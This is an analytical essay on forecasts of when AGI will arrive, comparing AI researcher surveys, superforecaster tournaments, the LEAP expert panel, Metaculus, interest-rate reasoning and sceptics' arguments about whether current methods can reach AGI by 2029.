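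Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering about occupations may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This could explain part of a gap measured over a century, but not the near-term difference. On average, respondents gave HLMI an 18 percent chance within ten years and FAOL a 6 percent chance. For disruption alone to cut 18 percent to 6, respondents would have to expect about a two-in-three chance of a disaster within the decade bad enough to prevent HLMI.

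The order of the questions is a more likely explanation for the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates. Before answering about FAOL, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People answering about HLMI were not asked these questions first. Thinking about hard cases may well have pushed the FAOL dates later. If so, the HLMI dates come from people who had thought less about the obstacles.

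The hard cases people named were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), then healthcare, management and the arts. Many respondents seem to have been thinking of work like their own. These answers do not fit well with 80,000 Hours' suggestion that they had in mind jobs like the priesthood, which might stay human by preference. AI has since advanced in mathematics and programming much faster than nearly everyone forecast, so some of the obstacles behind the late FAOL date already look weaker than in 2023.

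Respondents may also have misunderstood AI Impacts' questions. They may have taken "tasks" to mean computer work and "occupations" to include physical jobs. Some may have given the date when employers would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. If these misreadings were common, the HLMI answers are about cognitive work and are the better guide to AGI, while the FAOL answers are partly about robots and the pace of adoption. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by asking respondents what they had in mind.

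If the HLMI and FAOL questions are two noisy measurements of one belief, combining the answers makes sense, and the median year is closer to 2073 than to 2047. If respondents imagined two different events, the combined date describes neither. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement. Either way, the claim that AI researchers see a 10 percent chance within about five years holds for only one of two nearly identical questions, since the typical respondent's 10 percent year on the other was 2063.

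Articles about the survey rarely report the later date, the one for FAOL. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts has sometimes led with HLMI too. In *2022 ai expert survey results*, its announcement of the preliminary 2022 figures, it gave 37 years until HLMI as the headline figure and admitted that this "biasedly" left out the occupation questions.

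HLMI is nevertheless the more useful figure for judging AGI. A machine that can do every task can do every cognitive task, so AGI cannot come later than HLMI. Anyone with consistent beliefs must therefore consider AGI by the end of 2029 at least as likely as HLMI by then. On this reading, the 2023 survey's 15 percent for HLMI is a minimum for AGI, and so is the much lower FAOL figure. But this reasoning assumes consistent beliefs, and the gap between HLMI and FAOL shows that the respondents as a group did not have them.

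### Who answered, and who did not

The survey could be misleading if the 85 percent of invited researchers who didn't reply think differently from those who did. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey. They may also expect AGI later. Respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 18 percent within ten years. If the non-respondents would have given it 8 percent, the average for everyone invited would be below 10 percent.

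Grace replies that the response rate was normal and that there was little room for bias. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, but rates fall as mailing lists grow, and about 10 percent is typical for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have based their decision to take part on their views about danger. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95 percent reached the end.

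These points are a good answer to the charge that people quit the survey in protest. They are weaker evidence about dates, because Grace was mainly defending the survey's figures on human extinction. Her best check is that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction as the whole sample, 5 percent. Those respondents may still have given different dates for HLMI.

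The one measured bias that clearly affects dates made the forecast later rather than earlier. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A fully representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date, if nothing else changed. The invitation list can also miss researchers at companies that keep their work secret, because they may have no recent conference paper. These researchers are often the first to see what new models can do.

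Most respondents were also forecasting something outside their daily work. Only about 10 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Many of the others may have settled on a date for HLMI only when the survey asked for one, which would help explain why the wording affected their answers so strongly. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are AI experts with no known skill at forecasting, and that specialists in other subjects have often forecast poorly. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess, and recommend weighing that guess alongside technical trends and the judgement of experienced forecasters.

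## What superforecasters and forecasting platforms estimate

Unlike most AI researchers, superforecasters have excellent forecasting records, but mostly on geopolitical questions, and few of them work on AI. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 and gave the name to roughly the top 2 percent of its volunteers each year. The volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections, wars and currency movements, usually less than a year ahead.

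The project scored each forecast by its squared error, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80 percent forecast for an event that happens scores 0.04, and a 20 percent forecast scores 0.64. Few people can keep a low average over hundreds of questions by luck, and most superforecasters stayed ahead of the other volunteers in later years.

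Researchers usually publish a group's median forecast because individual errors partly cancel out and nobody knows in advance which member will be most accurate. The median also limits the influence of unusual answers. In January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety (2023), a group of very successful forecasters, each named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AGI. Six answers fell between 2034 and 2039, and the other two were 2050 and 2060. Those two late answers raised the average to 2041, while the median was 2038. Taking the median does not correct for something the whole group has overlooked.

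### One percent or 31 percent by 2030

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers after discussion. Some questions extended to 2100, so the institute could not score distant forecasts for accuracy and instead rewarded people for predicting what other capable forecasters would say. The forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

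*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports two questions about AGI. One asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The table shows each group's median answer.

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
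| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The AI experts' 9 percent is the median of only five answers, so it is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think. The spread of those five experts' forecasts tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42 percent. The superforecasters may have persuaded one another with good arguments, or they may have drifted towards the group's view.

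The other question asked when a single system would pass tests of conversation, exam questions and programming much like those on Metaculus, and also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median year was 2060, and they gave a 5 percent chance by 2035. The nine AI experts' median year was 2046, and they gave a 5 percent chance by 2029. The tournament had replaced Metaculus's model car assembly task with the Atari game, so no robot was needed, although 80,000 Hours treats the two definitions as the same.

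After the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI again, without prizes or teamwork. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. The median superforecaster gave this a 13 percent chance by 2070, well below the 20.5 percent for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. The stricter definition may explain some of the difference, but other answers were inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a 3.8 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in one year by 2070, but only a 3 percent chance of the same event by 2100. These long-range figures are therefore too rough to distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one, although superforecasters expected a long wait however the institute asked.

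The institute also fed some of the superforecasters' answers into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. With their answers, the model gave about a 3 percent chance by 2030 and 20 percent by 2050, compared with Cotra's own 8 and 46 percent. This is weak support for the 1 percent figure, because the same people supplied the inputs. According to 80,000 Hours, some of the superforecasters' predictions about the growth of training compute had already proved wrong.

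Samotsvety's eight forecasters met on 21 January 2023, less than three months after the tournament closed, and were far more confident that AGI was near. On average, they gave it a 31 percent chance by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100. (80,000 Hours reports the 2030 figure as about 28 percent, but Samotsvety's own table has 31.) The lowest of the eight estimates for 2030 was 20 percent, twenty times the tournament's median.

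Some of this gap comes from the definitions. Samotsvety asked when an AI could pass for human in a test against a person in the top 5 percent for general knowledge who could consult experts. At least half of the judges had to find the AI more human than at least a third of the human participants. The forecasters interpreted the test "in spirit" to avoid arguments over technicalities. The definition did not require physical skill, a low price or an announcement by a philosopher.

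ChatGPT also came out between the two forecasts, but it cannot explain most of the difference. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Samotsvety had already given AGI a 32 percent chance by late 2042, compared with the tournament superforecasters' estimate of about 20 percent by 2050.

Familiarity with AI probably matters more. Most of the Samotsvety forecasters had read or skimmed a long report on the dangers of advanced AI, discussed it over several weeks, and spent time using the latest models. Some still gave weight to statistical rules that estimate the chance of a first success from how long people have tried and failed, but the group increasingly reasoned year by year about what might speed up or delay progress. For example, a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could delay it. Samotsvety thought AGI by 2030 was about 20 percent more likely without such a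 crisis, which would raise its estimate from 31 percent to about 37 percent.

It is hard to say whether this familiarity made their forecast better. People who study a subject closely learn things that a quick judgement misses, but those who chose to study AGI may already have thought it was important and near. Samotsvety acknowledged this possibility, and also worried that its members had seen a biased selection of arguments. Its forecast is not independent of later ones with short timelines, because Eli Lifland, who contributed to the 2023 exercise, went on to make the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

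The Bostrom question resolves in 2030, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* points out, but a single outcome is very weak evidence about whether a small probability was the right size. If the answer is "no", the squared error would be 0.0001 for a forecast of 1 percent and 0.0081 for 9 percent, a difference that one ordinary question about an election could outweigh. Only a "yes" would clearly separate the two forecasts, with errors of 0.98 and 0.83.

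### The expert panel in spring 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the institute's newer project, in which experts including computer scientists, economists and people in industry make new forecasts every month. About 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI directly.

LEAP defines AGI as a system that is on the market, stays within a cost limit and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will recognise such a system before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

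Multiplying the experts' three conditional probabilities by 80 percent gives rough unconditional probabilities of 20, 40 and 60 percent. The median expert therefore thought AGI by 2039 was unlikely but entirely possible. Estimating the probability of AGI by the end of 2029 from these figures requires further assumptions, because all three dates are well after 2029.

In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but in 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts. However, the two groups of experts were quite different. Many of the 2022 experts specialised in threats to human survival, and people who choose that work may tend to expect AGI soon. The 2026 group, LEAP, includes economists and others who have less reason to expect it soon.

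Superforecasters also seem to have changed their minds more than experts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panelists to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

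Superforecasters also expected a nearer milestone sooner than the experts did. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. For the date of AGI, though, a three-year difference is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' own dates of 2039 and 2065.

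On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, including 11 percent for the highest level of importance. That is well above the roughly 20 percent chance they gave to AGI by 2039. Some of them may think AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI. The first figure is also an average, while the second comes from medians, so a minority with high expectations would affect them differently.

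The panelists answered before much of the progress of 2026. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half 80 percent of the time, and the median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most panelists had probably answered by then. Todd also found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than any other group except perhaps the public, so 2047 may not be an unbiased estimate.

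The Forecasting Research Institute's accounts of the next two waves, which ran until 7 July, give no new date for AGI. In the ninth wave, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster each saw a 50 percent chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on the market, so such a restriction could delay AGI's arrival under that definition even if a company had already built the system.

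There is also some doubt about what the 2050 forecast refers to. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives the detailed definition with its 90 percent thresholds, but a footnote describes the milestone as the first year in which commercially available AI outperforms the best humans at the great majority of non-physical tasks. Beating the best humans is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, but the footnote also drops the cost limit and the requirement to cover every occupation, which would make the milestone easier. The survey more likely used the detailed version, because a survey question needs exact thresholds. If some panelists had the footnote's standard in mind, their dates are probably too late for AGI as the main text defines it.

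### Asking a panel to predict its own verdict

Because LEAP counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half of the panel agrees, the institute will have a result it can score. People may argue for years about whether a system is really AGI, but anyone can count votes. The drawback is that a panelist has to predict both the technology and their colleagues' opinions of it:

P(majority agrees) = P(AGI) × P(majority agrees if AGI exists) + P(no AGI) × P(majority agrees if it does not)

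The difference matters a great deal for the next few years but hardly at all for 2100, because experts would have decades to notice AGI. Suppose a panelist gives AGI a 5 percent chance by the end of 2029. If the panel would need time to be convinced and had only a 60 percent chance of agreeing by then, the panelist's answer would fall to 3 percent. With the same 5 percent estimate, if the panel would recognise AGI at once but also had a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring that it had arrived, the answer would rise to nearly 10 percent.

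An earlier LEAP question had a more serious fault. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at that date. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain of the candidate's victory.

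Suppose someone sees a 25 percent chance of rapid progress, and expects 90 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent if it doesn't. Answering 30 percent (0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10) minimizes their expected squared error. If the scoring rule didn't square the error, the best answer would be 10 percent. Neither answer matches their belief of 25 percent. Many panelists probably did not work this out, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering a different question from the one asked.

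The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking experts to predict a panel's verdict, as a way to reward accuracy, and argued that one mistaken description did not undermine the report's main findings. That is fair, but the correction matters for AGI forecasts. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical work, so "a 23 percent chance by 2030" would have been some of the strongest expert evidence for AGI within a few years. An expected share of panelists' votes is not that kind of evidence. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because respondents estimated the probability of a majority, not the size of the vote.

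### Metaculus and its volunteers

Anyone can register on the forecasting site Metaculus and give a probability. The site combines the answers, giving more weight to recent ones. Its main AGI question, which uses the four tests set out earlier, has been open since August 2020.

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | – | 2040 | – |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
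| October 2025 | – | October 2033 | – |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | – |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

In 2020 the median was about 50 years away. It fell to April 2030 by early 2025, rose to October 2033 that autumn and was still in 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. By mid-2026 it had returned to late 2030. A straight line between the latest 25 and 50 percent dates gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2029, far above anything in the 2022 tournament. Within about eighteen months, the median moved more than three years later and then almost as far back, which shows how sensitive the forecast is to recent news.

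The large number of contributors offers only limited reassurance, because they volunteered for a question about AGI. Metaculus did not choose them for accuracy or draw them at random, and 80,000 Hours thinks they are unusually interested in AI. People who consider AGI remote and unrealistic have little reason to make a forecast, and even less to keep it updated. Metaculus has done well on near-term political and economic events, where users soon find out whether they were right. They may wait much longer for feedback on the AGI question, which is scheduled to close in 2199.

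Forecasts on other Metaculus questions fit poorly with the main one. In mid-2026, users expected a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass an easier set of tests without robotics, in September 2027. A separate group of 357 expected superintelligence about 28 months after that, or around January 2030. Together, these medians put superintelligence ten months before a system that can pass the four tests for general AI. Adding medians is only approximate, and robotics could delay the general system, but a superintelligence would presumably soon learn to assemble a model car. More likely, different people answered each question and few checked that the answers agreed.

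Manifold, where users bet with play money, has shown an expected year of 2036 for its copy of the main question. This doesn't necessarily conflict with an earlier median on Metaculus, because Manifold displays an average. A small chance that AGI takes until late in the century can make the average several years later while barely changing the median.

### What interest rates could reveal

Investors have real money at stake, so their expectations of AGI might show up in long-term interest rates. A standard economic model, the Ramsey rule, connects interest rates to growth:

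r = ρ + θg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. On this reasoning, low long-term rates are evidence that investors expect neither explosive growth nor catastrophe soon.

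The main objection is that investors may be wrong about AI, and that the few with better forecasts cannot easily correct the price. Someone who bets on higher interest rates may have to hold the position for years and take losses in the meantime. The reward could also be nearly worthless, because money would matter less if AI made everyone rich and would be useless if AI killed everyone.

The effect on interest rates may also be too small to detect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers LEAP's tenth wave, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, compared with about 2 percent in the past two decades. If investors saw a 10 percent chance of such a rise happening soon, it would add 0.10 × 3, or 0.3 percentage points, to interest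 rates with θ = 1. Ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can easily hide a change that small. If they thought AGI would bring growth of 30 percent a year, the same 10 percent chance would add 2.8 points, which would be hard to miss. Low rates are therefore better evidence against imminent explosive growth than against imminent AGI.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today. AI shares could also boom simply because investors expect profitable products that fall well short of AGI.

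## The case that AGI within a few years is very unlikely

The main reasons for putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 well below 10 percent are technical. Several prominent researchers think today's AI lacks an essential ability that more data and computing power will not supply. If they are right, reaching AGI by then would require someone to find the missing method, build a large system around it and make that system reliable, all in about three years.

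A sceptic's probability has two parts:

P(AGI by 2029) = P(present methods get there in time) + P(present methods don't, but a new one does)

Most criticism of language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is about whether this approach can lead to AGI. To justify a very low probability of AGI within a few years, a forecaster also needs a reason to think that no new method will arrive and mature in time.

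### What today's AI may lack

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. He thinks AI needs a "world model" that predicts the results of possible actions, so that it can compare them and plan. In January 2026 LeCun told an audience at Davos that nobody would reach human-level intelligence by training on text only, according to Fortune (2026). In April he called the industry's bet on language models "complete BS" in a talk at Brown University (2026).

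Part of LeCun's argument, in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, is that a child's visual cortex receives about as much information in the first four years of life as all the public text on the internet contains, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That works out to about 1.7 megabytes a second for a child who is awake eleven hours a day. LeCun wants AI to learn from video in a similar way, but without predicting every pixel, because most visual detail is unpredictable. His models instead predict an abstract summary of the scene, and they can already flag physically impossible events in a video.

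The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. People born blind become fully intelligent without any of that visual data, so it cannot be essential. They also learn from far less text than a language model does, which supports LeCun's broader point that people learn more efficiently. But the leading companies no longer train on text only. They also use images and reward models for solving problems by trial and error, so even if LeCun is right about text, he could be wrong about the companies' chances of reaching AGI within a few years.

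LeCun's view has not softened in 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*). Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some American cities, with remote staff to advise the cars, so LeCun presumably means a general system that can learn to drive as a teenager does. The lack of such a system would be strong evidence against high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers physical tasks, but much weaker evidence against AGI as Hassabis and LEAP define it, because neither definition includes driving.

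LeCun rarely gives dates. In 2024 he estimated that his own research plan would take at least a decade to reach human-level AI, and probably much longer, which puts it no earlier than 2034. His better-known remarks are about danger. In October 2026 he said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). That opinion doesn't imply that AGI is far off.

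Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for work on learning by trial and error, also doubts that language models lead to AGI. He wants systems that keep learning from the consequences of their own actions, whereas a language model does most of its learning before release. Yet in 2024 he gave a 25 percent chance that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030, and said they should aim for that date knowing they would probably miss it.

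Sutton's 25 percent chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 is large enough to matter, even though understanding intelligence is not the same as building it. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that, if the understanding comes by 2030, it comes early enough for a company to build AGI by the end of 2029. The chance of AGI by this route is then 0.25 × 0.40, or 10 percent, even if language models contribute nothing. Sutton has not made this calculation, and may have meant the 25 percent partly as encouragement. But the calculation shows that someone can reject language models as a route to AGI and still think AGI could come soon.

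François Chollet has changed his mind more than the others. In 2024 he said the industry's focus on language models had delayed AGI by five to ten years. He argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and that a model trained on vast amounts of data can score well on tests without having much of that ability. His organisation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

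ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's new model, scored 62.7 percent in September 2026 tests with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. It scored 99.9 percent with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median human participant on 96 percent of the levels. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 percent. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his forecast for AGI forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

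Chollet's change of mind deserves more weight than most because he designed the test to expose the weakness he thought language models had. But the games are much simpler than most jobs. Their rules are fixed, nothing happens until the player moves, and they end within a limited number of actions, while a new employee may need months to learn what a good result looks like.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has changed his views less. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, with objects and rules that a program can manipulate. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game in logical form and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found this "extraordinarily" vindicating, but said the key question was how robust the ability is. If AI needed symbolic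 world models and a commercial system now builds them, one of the obstacles he identified has shrunk, which weakens the case that AGI is far off.

Marcus calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says it is not a sign of AGI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he points out that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics already written in it. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like this. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which changed very little outside chess.

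The comparison with Deep Blue is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude also writes software and answers questions about law. Claude's need for a human guide is not strong evidence against AGI either. Almost no professional could prove the Riemann hypothesis with any amount of help, and most definitions of AGI require only the work that professionals do. Marcus's argument about checking is stronger. A developer can let a model attempt a proof a million times and reward only the valid attempts, but nobody can grade a million attempts at running a school. AI agents have so far done much worse at open-ended research than at problems with checkable answers.

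After Astra's release, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". These statements do little to settle the argument with Marcus or LeCun because, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes, neither man gave a definition or a test.

### A survey about a method, not a date

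In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 percent considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI.

The 76 percent is the share of researchers who thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI, though people sometimes cite it as a 76 percent chance that AGI is far off. "Unlikely" also does not mean impossible. Suppose the 76 percent gave scaling an average chance of 10 percent, and the remaining 24 percent gave it 60 percent. The average would be 0.76 × 0.10 + 0.24 × 0.60, or 22 percent. Suppose also that if scaling works at all, there is a 40 percent chance it does so by the end of 2029. The chance of AGI by then would be nearly 9 percent from scaling alone. These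 inputs are invented, but they are compatible with the survey.

The AAAI question was also about one method, so a researcher who expected a breakthrough next year could answer "very unlikely" and still think AGI was close. The result therefore does not contradict the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave HLMI an even chance by 2047. Many respondents may expect new ideas to arrive by then.

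The term "current approaches" is ambiguous. Since 2024 companies have trained models to reason at length before answering and connected them to tools that search, calculate and run code. One respondent might call this scaling and another a new approach. If developers reach AGI by adding several such improvements to language models, both the optimists and the 76 percent could say they were right. The survey is reasonable evidence that in early 2025 most researchers did not think bigger models would be enough, but they answered before the results that changed Chollet's forecast.

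### Multiplying ten steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* lists ten things that must all happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI with several wins in forecasting competitions, estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
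|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
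| War does not prevent it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not prevent it | 95% | 0.40% |

The arithmetic is correct, and the method is useful because people who picture a single path to AGI easily forget how many things could block it. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", so the result depends on whether the factors are fair.

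Multiplying the probabilities of several steps is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If five steps each look 50 percent likely and are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Suppose instead that AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each step has a 90 percent chance of success if AGI is easy and a 10 percent chance if it is hard. Each step still looks 50 percent likely on its own, but the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30 percent. This is because success at the first step is evidence that AGI is easy, which raises the chance of the second to 82 percent.

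Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted for this problem. They assumed, for example, that if AGI were on its way, companies would build chip factories much faster, and war and regulation would become more likely. But they may not have adjusted enough. An AI that learned faster than people do could help design better chips and more efficient versions of itself, yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would rapidly speed up hardware progress and gave the cost target only a 16 percent chance. The cost and production steps also overlap, since an AI that needs little computing power is both cheap to run and easy to supply with chips.

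They also say they haven't left out any routes to AGI, because they described each step in general terms. But they give little weight to the possibility that a company could build an expensive AGI, use it only for AI research, and let it find ways to cut its own running costs. The second step is also stricter than necessary. An AI could take as long as a person to learn a profession and still be useful, because the company could then copy it a million times.

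The definition lowers the result further. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were answering a contest question about AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they took this to require large-scale use. An AI that beat every expert but cost $1,000 an hour would not count, nor would one that could do every office job but had no body. Most definitions in this debate are less demanding. LEAP's allows five times the cost of human labour, or $300 an hour for a professional who costs $60.

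Their own figures imply a much higher probability for a less demanding milestone. Leaving out the steps on cost, robots and mass production gives 0.60 × 0.40, or 24 percent by 2043. The five steps about regulation, delay, war, pandemics and depression together have a 38 percent chance of going well, which reduces this to 9 percent. The calculation is rough, because they estimated the later steps for a world with cheap AGI, but it raises the chance from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11 without changing any of their probabilities.

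Events since 2023 have made their reasoning on the first three steps outdated. They wrote that no one knew how to build the algorithms, which is harder to maintain now that AI can prove famous conjectures and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra's results are direct evidence on the second step, because it learned most of the games in fewer actions than a typical person, although only in a very simple setting.

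Their estimate of the computing power AGI would need has held up worst. They based it on the human brain, which they estimated performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that, so their range starts at about 10¹⁶. A language model that uses a trillion parameters at a time performs roughly two trillion operations for each fragment of a word it writes. At 50 fragments a second, that is about 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hundredth of the bottom of their range. The brain now looks like a poor guide to how much computing power useful AI needs, although AGI may have to reason for much longer or run as many copies at once.

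The robot step and the risks of war and regulation have held up better. If a reader today raises the probability for algorithms to 90 percent, learning to 80, cost to 60 and production to 70, and leaves the rest unchanged, the result is 6.8 percent by 2043, or 11 percent without the robot step. Even generous revisions leave cheap, widely used AGI fairly unlikely by 2043, and less likely still by the end of 2029. Someone who means that kind of AGI can defend a probability well below 10 percent. The argument is much less persuasive for a system that does cognitive work at a high price.

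### Less than one chance in a thousand

According to one argument made in 2025, the chance of AGI before 2033 is well below 0.1 percent. Its first premise is that test scores are misleading. Developers prefer tests that a computer can mark and on which their models can improve, so high scores may reflect memorised patterns more than general intelligence. The second is that paid work is a better guide, and AI had brought little benefit there at the time. In an experiment by the evaluator METR, programmers were 19 percent less productive when they used AI. The third is that developers will soon run short of training text and of money for ever larger models. On this view, AGI needs a new approach, which is extremely unlikely to go from first idea to working system in seven years.

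Much of the evidence behind the early premises is now out of date. The sceptic who made the argument proposed asking a language model for a new scientific discovery, or having it play a video game it had never seen, and expected it to fail at both. Astra has since done well at unfamiliar games. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists discoveries that AI helped produce in ten days of November 2026. They include the Riemann proof, proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and solutions to several combinatorial conjectures, which a 16-year-old found with AI on her laptop. These results refute the claim that language models discover nothing, but people still chose the problems and suggested the first strategies, so the models may still need direction.

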